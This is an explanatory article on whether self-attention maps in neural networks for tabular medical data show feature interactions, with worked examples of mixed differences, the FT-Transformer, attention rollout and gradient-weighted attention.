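# Self-attention as evidence of feature interactions in neural networks for tabular medical data

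## Feature interactions and how self-attention works on a patient table

Hospitals keep much of their patient data in tables, with one row per patient and one column per fact. In machine learning, each column is called a feature. Examples include age, a blood test result, a genetic variant, and whether the patient is on a ventilator. A predictive model takes one row and returns a number, such as the patient's risk of death or expected days in intensive care. Some of these models are neural networks that use self-attention, the mechanism at the core of large language models. In a language model, self-attention updates the representation of each word with information from the other words. In a table, it does the same with columns. To do this, the network computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every ordered pair of columns. These weights form a square grid called an attention map.

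Researchers often use such maps to explain what a medical model has learned. In *RobIn*, Organisciak, Shum and colleagues (2022) trained a network to distinguish schizophrenia from other conditions using records of 151 psychiatric patients in Lagos, and presented a heatmap of its self-attention weights as a picture of "attribute interactivity". Doctors usually interpret a blood test in context, because the same result can mean different things at 40 and at 80. If a map shows a strong link between age and a blood test, readers may conclude that the model also interprets the test according to age.

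A model's attention map can link two clinical features. Whether the model has used them jointly depends on what joint use means and on what an attention weight does inside the network.

### What counts as an interaction

Two features interact in a function when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Take a function f of two yes/no features, and write f(1,0) for its output when the first is present and the second absent. The mixed difference is

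f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The mixed difference can be regrouped as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of the first feature when the second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. If the two effects are equal, the mixed difference is zero and the features' effects add. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the interaction contrast. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives figures from a Dutch study of deaths after a heart attack. Among patients with depression, mortality was 25.2 percentage points higher in those with diabetes than in those without it. Among patients without depression, it was 9.8 points higher, so the mixed difference is 15.4 points.

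Numerical features need one more step. One picks two values for each, say ages 50 and 80 and lactate levels of 2 and 4 mmol/L, holds every other feature fixed, and computes the same four-term sum. The features are free of interaction only if the sum is zero for every such choice. (Shapley interaction values and second derivatives are more elaborate measures of the same kind of thing.)

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, define interaction for any number of features. Two features do not interact in a function f if f equals a sum of two functions, one without the first feature and one without the second. Three features do not interact if f equals a sum of three functions, each without a different one of the three. In their example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), features 1 and 2 interact as a pair, and features 2, 3 and 4 have a higher-order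 interaction, a joint effect that no sum of single-feature and pairwise effects can reproduce.

Neural networks easily produce interactions, even without attention. For example, suppose a single unit adds two yes/no features, coded as 1 and 0, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit outputs 1 when both features are "yes" and 0 in the other three cases, so its mixed difference is 1. Tsang and colleagues point out that interactions arise in ordinary feedforward networks wherever a nonlinear unit of this kind combines features.

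### The same risks can interact on one scale and add on another

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people with neither of two risk factors, 20% of those with only the first, 30% of those with only the second and 49% of those with both. Logistic regression and most neural network classifiers add contributions on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a risk p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

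| Factors present | Risk | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.197 |
| First only | 0.20 | −1.386 |
| Second only | 0.30 | −0.847 |
| Both | 0.49 | −0.040 |
| **Mixed difference** | **0.09** | **−0.004** |

Whether these four risks show an interaction depends on the scale. In probability, the interaction is clearly positive, because people with both factors have a risk nine percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts. In log-odds, there is practically no interaction. The first factor multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the second by 3.86, which predicts a factor of 8.68 for both, and the actual factor is 8.65. In risk ratios, the interaction is negative. The factors separately double and triple the risk, which predicts a ratio of 6 for both, but the actual ratio is 4.9.

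In real data too, the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives lung cancer risks of 0.0011 for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.0095 for smoking alone, 0.0067 for asbestos alone and 0.0450 for both. The mixed difference is +0.0299, a strong positive interaction. On the risk-ratio scale the interaction is negative, because the joint effect is 0.78 times the product of the separate effects.

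If both factors affect risk on their own, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Absence of interaction in risk means p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀, and absence of interaction in risk ratios means p₁₁p₀₀ = p₁₀p₀₁. If both hold, substituting the first equation into the second gives (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, so at least one factor has no effect on its own. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale carries little information, since it may mean only that both exposures have an effect. They favour absolute risk for decisions. With their figures, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although comparing risk ratios would favour starting with non-smokers' homes.

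Some interactions appear on more than one scale. In the diabetes figures above, the relative risk is also higher with depression (2.16 against 1.73), so the interaction is present on both scales. When a treatment helps one group and harms another, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction.

Cut-offs also matter for numerical features. *Joint association and interaction of lipoprotein(a) and hyperuricemia with long-term outcomes* reports on a cohort of patients with chronic total occlusion, a complete and long-standing blockage of a coronary artery. The blood fat lipoprotein(a) and high uric acid interacted on the additive scale but not significantly on the multiplicative scale. When the researchers raised the lipoprotein(a) threshold from 300 to 500 mg/L, only one of their three additive measures stayed significant. They warn against taking the result as proof of a biological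 interaction. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* states more generally that neither scale implies a particular biological mechanism.

Any claim about interactions in a neural network must therefore specify which output it concerns. A typical classifier computes log-odds and then converts them to a probability. Even if the log-odds are additive in the features, the probabilities will show interactions between almost any two features that have an effect. An attention map does not show which of these two scales an interaction applies to.

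### Three things people call an interaction

The word "interaction" has a second problem, which is that neighbouring fields use it for different things.

- *Dependence between features* concerns how columns go together among patients. The outcome plays no part in it.
- *Interaction in the outcome* concerns the disease: the effect of one factor on what happens to patients depends on another factor.
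- *Interaction in the model* concerns the function f that a trained network computes, whatever the truth about patients may be.

Blood pressure illustrates dependence between features. *Transformer-based model for predicting length of stay in intensive care unit* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) predicted how long 521 sepsis patients would stay in intensive care, using sixteen features that include systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. Mean pressure is roughly a weighted average of the other two, so the three columns are strongly correlated in any group of patients, even if each has a purely additive effect on length of stay, or none. Phenylketonuria, an example from Kowall and colleagues, illustrates an interaction in the outcome, because the inherited defect and dietary phenylalanine cause the disease only in combination.

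An interaction in the model is easier to establish than either, at least in principle, because we can feed the network any row, including rows for patients who never existed, and compute the mixed difference directly. But the model's interactions may differ from those in the disease. A logistic regression without product terms has no interactions in its log-odds, even if the factors interact strongly in patients, and a flexible network trained on a small table may learn interactions that are only noise.

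Dependence also makes the other two harder to identify. Suppose two yes/no features are equal for every patient in a table. A model that outputs their product and a model that outputs the first feature alone then agree on every patient. The product has a mixed difference of 1 and the single feature has a mixed difference of 0, but the data give no reason to prefer either model. According to *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024), the predictive power of two groups of features reflects both their interactions and their dependence, so measuring accuracy does not separate the two without a special decomposition.

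Papers on attention maps switch between these meanings, sometimes without notice. In *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) treat the attention map as a graph of "feature interactions" and define the true graph by conditional independence. Two features have no edge between them if, once all the other columns are known, neither carries information about the other. The outcome is one of the columns, so an edge can join a feature to the outcome. An edge between two input features means that they are dependent given the other columns, which does not require a nonzero mixed difference in any function.

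Which meaning a reader needs depends on their purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction, and so need an explanation of the model, with scientists who search gene-activity data for the genes that matter and need an explanation of the data. Similarly, "the model uses lactate differently in older patients" is a separate claim from "lactate matters more in older patients", and evidence for one can be worthless for the other. The model produces the attention map, so it is natural to check the map against the model first.

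### One patient's row through an FT-Transformer

The FT-Transformer ("FT" stands for "feature tokenizer") is a standard design for self-attention on tables. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) introduced it and tested it on eleven public datasets. It had the best average rank among the neural networks, but ensembles of decision trees still beat it on some datasets.

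An example patient is 84 years old, is on a ventilator and has a lactate of 5.1 mmol/L. (Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen.) These three features are enough to show every step of self-attention. Networks usually work with rescaled numbers. Using the means and standard deviations in Kim and colleagues' sepsis table, we get about 1.0 for both this patient's age and lactate, which is one standard deviation above average.

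**Tokens.** The network first turns each feature into a token, a vector that represents that feature for that patient. For a numerical feature j with value xⱼ the token is

Tⱼ = bⱼ + xⱼ · Wⱼ,

where bⱼ and Wⱼ are vectors that the network learns for that column. With two-number vectors, b = (0.2, 0.1) and W = (0.5, −1.0), a lactate of 1.0 gives the token (0.7, −0.9), and an average lactate, which is 0 after rescaling, gives (0.2, 0.1). For a categorical feature the network looks up a learned vector for the category, one for "ventilated" and another for "not ventilated", and adds the column's bias. In the default configuration of Gorishniy and colleagues each token has 192 numbers.

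The network then adds an output token, often called CLS, which it will use at the end to make the prediction. This token starts as the same learned vector for every patient, so it carries no patient data yet. Our patient now has four tokens.

**Queries, keys and values.** From each token the network computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token with three learned matrices. Stacked row by row, the results form the matrices Q, K and V, and the attention step is

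softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of each query and key. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. QKᵀ holds one score for every ordered pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which makes every row positive with a sum of 1.

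Take the row for the lactate token, with d = 4, an invented query of (2, 0, 1, 1) and invented keys:

| Token receiving weight | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output token | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Age | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| Lactate | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Ventilator | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

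The exponentials add up to 13.83, so age has a weight of 7.39/13.83 = 0.53. The network then uses the weights to average the value vectors. If the values, shortened to two numbers each, are (0, 0) for the output token, (1, 0) for age, (0, 1) for lactate and (1, 1) for the ventilator, the average is (0.73, 0.39). The lactate token receives this average, and much of it comes from age.

If lactate attends strongly to age, a heatmap would show a dark square in the lactate row under the age column. The square in the age row under the lactate column could still be pale, because it is computed from age's query and lactate's key. The weights are also specific to this patient. A 50-year-old has a different age token and therefore a different age key, which changes the weights in the lactate row.

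Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming extreme. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the numbers in the queries and keys have a variance of about 1, their dot product has a variance of about d, and that large scores push softmax towards giving nearly all the weight to a single token, which makes training difficult. In the small example, the weight on age would be 0.78 without the division.

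The network runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and its own attention map, and another learned matrix combines the heads' results. Gorishniy and colleagues use eight heads.

The **residual connection** adds the attention output to the original token. The lactate token therefore keeps its own content whatever its attention weights are, so a weight of 0.20 on itself does not mean that 80% of the lactate information is lost.

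The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately through a small two-step network with a nonlinearity between the steps, and again adds the result to the token. By this point the lactate token also holds information about age, so this layer is one place where lactate and age can interact in the sense of the mixed difference.

An attention step and a feed-forward step make up one layer. Each step begins with a normalisation that brings the numbers in a token to a common scale, but Gorishniy and colleagues had to remove the first one in the network to get good performance. Their experiments allowed one to four layers on some tables and one to six on others.

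After the last layer, the network uses only the output token to make its prediction. It normalises this token, sets its negative entries to zero and computes a weighted sum of the entries. For a yes/no outcome, this sum is the log-odds.

In the final layer, only the output token's row of weights can affect the prediction, because the network discards the other tokens' outputs from that layer. In a single-layer FT-Transformer, the weights between lactate and age therefore have no influence on the prediction. A weight between two features can matter only if a later layer carries its result into the output token. Other designs differ. For example, Kim and colleagues' sepsis network adds the feature tokens to the output token before it predicts, so the weights between features do affect the prediction.

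With sixteen features and an output token, each head produces 17 × 17 = 289 attention weights per patient. A network with two layers of eight heads produces 4,624 weights per patient, compared with 120 pairs of features. A single "attention map" in a paper therefore usually shows a selection or an average of these weights.

### What is different about medical tables

Gorishniy and colleagues ran their tests on datasets of 20,640 to about 1.2 million rows. Kim and colleagues had 521 patients, and about 313 remained for each round of training after they set aside test and validation data. The default FT-Transformer has 929,000 adjustable parameters for a table of 100 numerical features. For a table of sixteen, it would have about 900,000, or nearly 3,000 per training patient. *MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark of models for tables, cautions that the FT-Transformer may overfit when samples are few,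 meaning that it may fit chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new patients.

Interactions are harder to estimate than single effects because they depend on the patients who have both features. In Kim and colleagues' table, 171 patients were on a ventilator and 86 had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If the two were unrelated, about 28 patients would have both. A risk of 49% estimated from 28 patients has a standard error of about nine percentage points, as large as the mixed difference in the worked example above.

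Judging by the accuracy figures from the same study, there may be little interaction for an attention map to show. Multiple linear regression, which is additive, explained 22% of the variation in length of stay. The FT-Transformer explained 26% and the study's own network 29%. Random forests and boosted trees, which can easily represent interactions but were run on default settings, explained about 10%. The best network therefore explained seven percentage points more than the additive model, and curved effects of single features may account for some or all of that gain.

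Laboratory values and vital signs also overlap heavily, as the three blood pressures do. When several columns carry nearly the same information, chance can determine which one the model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such collinearity no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Part of the argument is that random sampling and tie-breaking can put any one of a group of interchangeable features first in a trained model. Links between pairs of features probably have the same problem.

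Kim and colleagues left out patients with missing data. Organisciak and colleagues could not, since most of their patients lacked at least one of the 31 attributes, so they entered −1 for every missing value. They found that this worked better than filling in estimates, probably because it showed the network which values were missing. It also changes what a link on the map can mean. Doctors order tests for reasons, so a strong weight on an attribute may reflect whether someone recorded it rather than the result.

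Mixed feature types complicate both encoding the table and measuring interactions. Organisciak and colleagues gave each text category a number, which placed "mute", "normal" and "incoherent" speech on a line in an order with no clinical meaning. The FT-Transformer avoids this by looking up a separate vector for each category. Even then, a mixed difference needs two values of each feature to compare. A yes/no feature has only one such pair, but lactate has many, so the strength of an interaction between age and lactate depends on the values compared.

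### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. This may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt the explanation.

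The distinction applies largely unchanged in medicine. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies it to predictions for patients who lack some of the tests. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, describes plausibility as agreement with domain knowledge and what it calls fidelity as agreement with the model, and recommends testing the two separately. Most doctors will find a map that links age with kidney function sensible, but they know the link from patients and would find the map just as sensible if the network made no use of that link.

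For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They add that calling a model "inherently interpretable", as some had done with attention, is only a claim until somebody tests it. They also think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

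*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score falls when the features that an explanation names are deleted. Another, sufficiency, tests whether the score stays about the same when only those features are kept.

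Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree when features interact. If a model's score is additive, the drop from deleting the named features and the drop from deleting all the others add up to a fixed total, so an explanation that does well on one measure does well on the other. But if a model raises an alarm only when lactate is high and the patient is on a ventilator, an explanation that names only lactate gets opposite results. Deleting lactate stops the alarm, which is a perfect result for comprehensiveness, but keeping only lactate also stops it, which is a complete failure of sufficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests of heatmaps generally assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, and an interaction violates that assumption.

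A claim that two features interact therefore needs its own test. Suppose someone reads a strong attention weight between lactate and age as a sign that the model combines them. That reading is faithful to the extent that the model's mixed difference, computed on a stated scale and at stated values, is large for lactate and age and small for pairs with weak attention weights.

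## How attention weights are turned into interaction maps

For every patient, a transformer computes many more attention weights than there are pairs of features. Researchers select, average or multiply these weights to get one number per pair. There is no standard procedure, and different procedures can rank different pairs highest.

### Attention as a way to combine features

*AutoInt* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2018) is an early example from online advertising and recommendation, where the task is to predict whether a person will click on an advertisement or like a film. Such predictions often depend on several features together. In the paper's example, whether a video game suits a ten-year-old boy depends on his age, his sex and the type of product. Experts used to write down useful combinations by hand, and Song and colleagues designed a network to find them automatically. They define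 a combination as a non-additive function of several features, which is essentially what Tsang and colleagues call an interaction.

AutoInt turns each feature into a token and passes the tokens through "interacting layers". For each token, a layer computes an attention-weighted average of all the tokens, adds a transformed copy of the original token, and sets negative entries to zero. After the last layer, AutoInt joins all the feature tokens into one vector and computes the probability from that vector instead of from a separate output token, so every row of every attention map can affect the prediction.

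Song and colleagues argue that stacking these layers produces combinations of more and more features. One layer can combine features in pairs, because setting negative entries to zero is a nonlinear step. A second layer can combine four features by merging a token that holds features 1 and 2 with one that holds features 3 and 4. This argument is about what the network can represent, so it does not imply that a large weight marks a combination the network has learned. The number of layers also does not limit how many features can interact, because each token averages over all features at once, and even a single layer can therefore produce joint effects of three or more.

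They then displayed the weights as heatmaps, using a table of film ratings with seven columns. For one user who liked a film, they picked out the squares linking sex, age and genre and read them as the combination "male, 18 to 24, action and thriller". They found this reasonable because young men tend to like such films. They also averaged the weights over the whole dataset and identified four combinations, including sex, age and genre together. But a heatmap has squares only for pairs, so they inferred the three-way combination from a region that contained several strong pairs.

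Without any interacting layer, AutoInt is a weighted sum of single features. Its accuracy in predicting film ratings rose sharply when Song and colleagues added the first interacting layer, and levelled off at three layers. This is good evidence that the model uses some combinations of features, but it does not identify which ones. The only support for the squares highlighted in the attention map is that they look sensible.

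### Attention that scores single features

Not every attention weight in a tabular network refers to a pair. Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, use a simpler design that multiplies each feature by its own weight. The weights for a row x are softmax(Wx + b), where W is a learned square matrix with a row and a column for every feature. They describe the entries of W as relations between features. But they wanted a ranking of single features, and all three of their scores give one number per feature:

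- the average weight over all rows of the table
- the average over only the rows that the network predicts correctly
- the softmax of the diagonal of W, which needs no data once the network is trained

The off-diagonal entries are arguably closer to interactions than the weights in AutoInt are. For example, the entry in the lactate row and age column controls how a patient's age changes the multiplier on lactate. The off-diagonal entries are not shown separately in any of these scores.

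*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) also gives scores per feature. The network processes a row in several steps. Each step has a mask, which is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, many of them exactly 0. The network multiplies the features by the mask, so a feature with a zero plays no direct part in that step. Arık and Pfister then average the masks across steps, giving more weight to steps that contribute more to the decision.

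Two features that pass the same mask can interact in that step, but the step may also only add their effects. A mask can also fail to reveal an interaction. In one of the artificial datasets on which Arık and Pfister tested TabNet, the outcome depends on features 1 and 2 for some rows and on features 3 to 6 for others, and the value of feature 11 determines which. Feature 11 therefore interacts with each of features 1 to 6. No single mask contains a link between feature 11 and feature 1, so finding that interaction requires comparing the masks of rows with different values of feature 11.

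### The output token's row and the feature-to-feature block

A transformer with an output token produces both kinds of score. In a map of 17 × 17 weights, the output token's row contains sixteen weights on features, which describe how much each feature's token feeds the token that makes the prediction. Gorishniy and colleagues averaged these rows to get feature importances for the FT-Transformer. High weights on both lactate and the ventilator mean that both feed the prediction, but their effects may simply add.

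People look for interactions in the 16 × 16 block of weights between features. Dubbeldam and colleagues point out that a table's attention map always has the same size because the number of columns is fixed, which lets them treat the map as a graph. In a language model, the size of the map changes with the length of the sentence. A strong link in this block makes a pair of features a candidate for an interaction, because one token has taken in content from the other, but a later step may or may not combine the two in a non-additive way.

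The last layer of an FT-Transformer contains no candidate feature pairs, because only the output token's row of attention weights affects the prediction there. Pairs have to be read from an earlier layer.

### Averaging, symmetry and normalisation

Most published maps are averages over patients. Averaging reduces noise, but it can also hide interactions, because an interaction means that a feature matters differently in different patients. Suppose the attention weight from lactate to age is 0.6 in patients on a ventilator and 0.2 in everyone else. If a third of the patients are on a ventilator, the averaged map shows 0.33 and doesn't show that the two groups differ.

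Averaging over heads has a similar drawback. If one head of eight gives a pair a weight of 0.8 and the other seven give it 0.05, the average is 0.14. A pair to which all eight heads give 0.15 would rank higher. Taking the largest weight instead of the mean avoids this, but then a single unimportant head can determine the ranking.

The map also has two weights for every pair, while a mixed difference has no direction. Take a layer with these weights for three features:

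| Token that is updated | Weight on lactate | Weight on ventilator | Weight on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ventilator | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Lactate's attention weight on the ventilator is 0.7, but the ventilator's weight on lactate is only 0.1. Dubbeldam and colleagues accept such differences in strength and require only that both weights be zero if the two features have no true link, and positive if they do. Taking the mean or the larger of the two weights gives a single score.

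The diagonal holds the weight that each token gives to itself, which says nothing about pairs. One can delete it and rescale each row so that the remaining weights add up to 1. The lactate row then becomes 0.875 for the ventilator and 0.125 for age. The choices lead to different results:

| Pair | Mean of the two weights | Larger weight | Mean after removing the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate and ventilator | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
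| Ventilator and age | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Lactate and age | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

In the same network, the ventilator and age are the strongest pair if we score each pair by the mean of its two attention weights, but lactate and the ventilator are the strongest if we use the larger weight.

Even with the diagonal removed, every row must add up to 1. A feature that interacts with nothing still spreads this total over the other features, and in a small table each of them gets a sizeable part. A feature with five real partners splits the same total among them. Weights from different rows are therefore not on a common scale, so Dubbeldam and colleagues undo the normalisation before comparing a map with a known graph.

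### Attention rollout

Averaging over layers is also a problem because each layer mixes information from different tokens. After the first layer, the ventilator token holds some information about age, so a weight on that token in the second layer is partly a weight on age. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such weights back to the original inputs. They developed it for language models, but it works the same way for tables.

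Rollout first averages the heads in each layer. It then accounts for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own content, by mixing the attention matrix A half and half with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the matrix above, 0.5A + 0.5I is

| Token that is updated | From lactate | From ventilator | From age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
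| Ventilator | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

After one layer, the link from lactate to age is 0.05. Now suppose that a second layer has the same weights. Information about age can reach the lactate token by three routes, and rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products:

| Where the information about age is after layer 1 | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Product |
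|---|---|---|---|
| In the lactate token | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| In the ventilator token | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| In the age token | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| **Total** | | | **0.170** |

The link has risen from 0.05 to 0.17, and more than half of it comes from paths through the ventilator token. Multiplying the two matrices gives these totals for all pairs of tokens at once. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the same sum for the output token of a language model.

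The half-and-half mixture is a convention. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) replaces it with an adjustable share and describes the result as a Markov chain, in which a walker starts at lactate and, at each layer, moves to a token with the probability given by the table. The entry of 0.17 is the walker's chance of ending at age, which would be 0.48 without the identity matrix. How much a token really keeps depends on the size of the vectors that the network adds, which rollout does not account for.

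It is tempting to read the route from age through the ventilator to lactate as a three-way interaction. But a three-way interaction among yes/no features requires that the mixed difference of two features changes with the third, so that

[f(1,1,1) − f(1,0,1) − f(0,1,1) + f(0,0,1)] − [f(1,1,0) − f(1,0,0) − f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,0)]

is not zero. Rollout computes nothing of the kind. It treats the final lactate token as a fixed mixture of the original tokens, with 0.385 from lactate, 0.445 from the ventilator and 0.17 from age. If the network predicted from a weighted sum of such mixtures, the effects of the three features would simply add, and every mixed difference would be zero. So if rollout's assumptions were exactly right, the model would have no interactions at all. Interactions come from the parts that rollout leaves out: the feed-forward layers, and the fact that the attention weights themselves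 change with the patient's values.

The two-step route from age through ventilator to lactate also need not involve the ventilator's value, since the ventilator token may only pass on information about age, in the same way whether or not the patient is on a ventilator. Conversely, the feed-forward layer can combine all three features without a two-step route if ventilator and age both reach the lactate token in one step.

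Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three routes carry 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05, which add up to a link of 0.40 instead of 0.17. Other researchers later proved that attention flow is related to Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among features.

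Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a pretrained model for judging sentiment, however, none of the three had a correlation above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance. Rollout can therefore clearly improve on raw weights, at least for some models. But both tests concern the importance of single words, so neither checks whether a strong link between two words means that they interact. Abnar and Zuidema also advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

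### What happens to rollout in deep tabular networks

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) applied rollout to a medical table in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements and related variables, with 12,744 people in the training set. They computed a rollout map for each person and then averaged the maps.

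Averaging attention maps across patients before multiplying them across layers can give a different result from multiplying first. Suppose one patient has a strong link from lactate to the ventilator in the second layer but almost none from the ventilator to age in the first, and another patient has the reverse. The route from age to lactate is weak in both patients, but it looks fairly strong if we average their maps before multiplying.

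The rows of the rollout map became almost identical as the networks got deeper. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the total difference between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 1 if two rows have no weight in common and 0 if all rows are the same. In the three-feature example, it falls from 0.65 after one layer to 0.37 after two. In their trained networks, it was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and about 0.0000015 with 20.

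When all rows are the same, the map no longer contains information about pairs. If albumin has a high value in every row, it is "linked" equally to every feature, and the map gives only one score per feature. The pairwise pattern vanished from the maps of deeper networks, but accuracy stayed about the same, with networks of every depth explaining close to 69% of the variation in age. This loss of contrast comes largely from multiplying many averaging matrices and is not evidence that deep networks use fewer interactions.

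Training changed the remaining scores, which were almost uniform in untrained networks but clearly favoured some features in trained ones. Biccari and colleagues nevertheless say that rollout is a way to study how attention spreads information, not a faithful explanation of the prediction.

### Maximum-probability paths

Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, look for the strongest route instead of adding up all routes. They first group related columns, such as all distances or all soil types in a table about forests, and give each group one token.

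With several heads per layer, each step of a path would have several weights. To avoid averaging them, Treviño Gavito and colleagues train two networks. The "teacher" has two layers with four heads each. The "student" has four layers with one head each and learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions. They then draw the student as a graph, with one node for each group at each layer and the attention weights as connections. The probability of a path is the product of its weights. If each connection's length is the negative logarithm of its weight, the most probable path is also the shortest, so it can be found with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

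If both layers use the three-feature matrix and the identity matrix is left out, the strongest path passes through all three features and has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The method keeps only the group at the input end of this path as the best explanation. To find a second group, it deletes that starting point and searches again. The resulting short ranking of groups does not identify any interactions, and the method cannot detect an interaction between two columns in the same group.

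The path may describe the student's reasoning rather than the teacher's. The student predicted forest types nearly as well as the teacher, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.969 and 0.976 respectively, but two networks can reach the same predictions in different ways. The student's training also rewards evenly spread attention weights, which directly affects the paths. Treviño Gavito and colleagues say they aim for "a plausible, but not necessarily faithful rationale" for a prediction.

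They report that their method usually agrees with others. On average, its top two groups include at least one of any other method's top two for more than 75% of samples. This is weaker evidence than it seems because two of their three datasets have only four and five groups, where two random selections of two groups would overlap 83% and 70% of the time, respectively.

### Weighting attention by gradients

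Rollout gives the same map whether it is used to explain why a model predicted death or why it might have predicted survival. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) criticise rollout for this and for mixing links that raise an outcome's score with links that lower it. They use gradients to address both problems. The gradient for an attention weight is the rate at which the model's score for the chosen outcome would change if that weight increased slightly.

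*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents the simpler version of the method. This version multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, replaces negative products with zero and averages the results over the heads. Suppose one head gives the link from lactate to age a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4, and another gives it a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −0.3. The products are 0.20 and −0.18. The second becomes zero, so the link gets a value of 0.10, whereas a plain average of the weights would be 0.55.

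To combine the layers, the method starts with a relevance matrix R equal to the identity matrix. At each layer it replaces R with R + ĀR, where Ā is the matrix of averaged products. This adds up routes much as rollout does. (The 2020 version multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. To get that score, it divides the model's output backwards through the network, layer by layer.)

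Using gradients removes some links that cannot affect the chosen score. In the last layer of an FT-Transformer, the weights between features have gradients of zero, so the method drops them, whereas a plain average over layers would keep them. But the method also discards links that lower the score, so one has to run it again for the opposite outcome to see them.

The gradient concerns a small change in an attention weight, whereas the mixed difference concerns changes in two features. The link between age and lactate can therefore have a large gradient even if age reaches the prediction through the lactate token and its effect simply adds to that of lactate. In practice, users usually read only the output token's row of the final matrix, which gives one score per feature. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also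 uses the method to score single features when testing it on hospital records.

### Why tabular foundation models are harder to read

All these procedures assume that each token stands for one known feature, or at least one known group of features. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, TabICL and LimiX, often break this assumption. They are pretrained on a very large number of tables and can then predict on a new table without retraining. They alternate between attention across columns and attention across rows, and the column attention looks much like an ordinary attention map.

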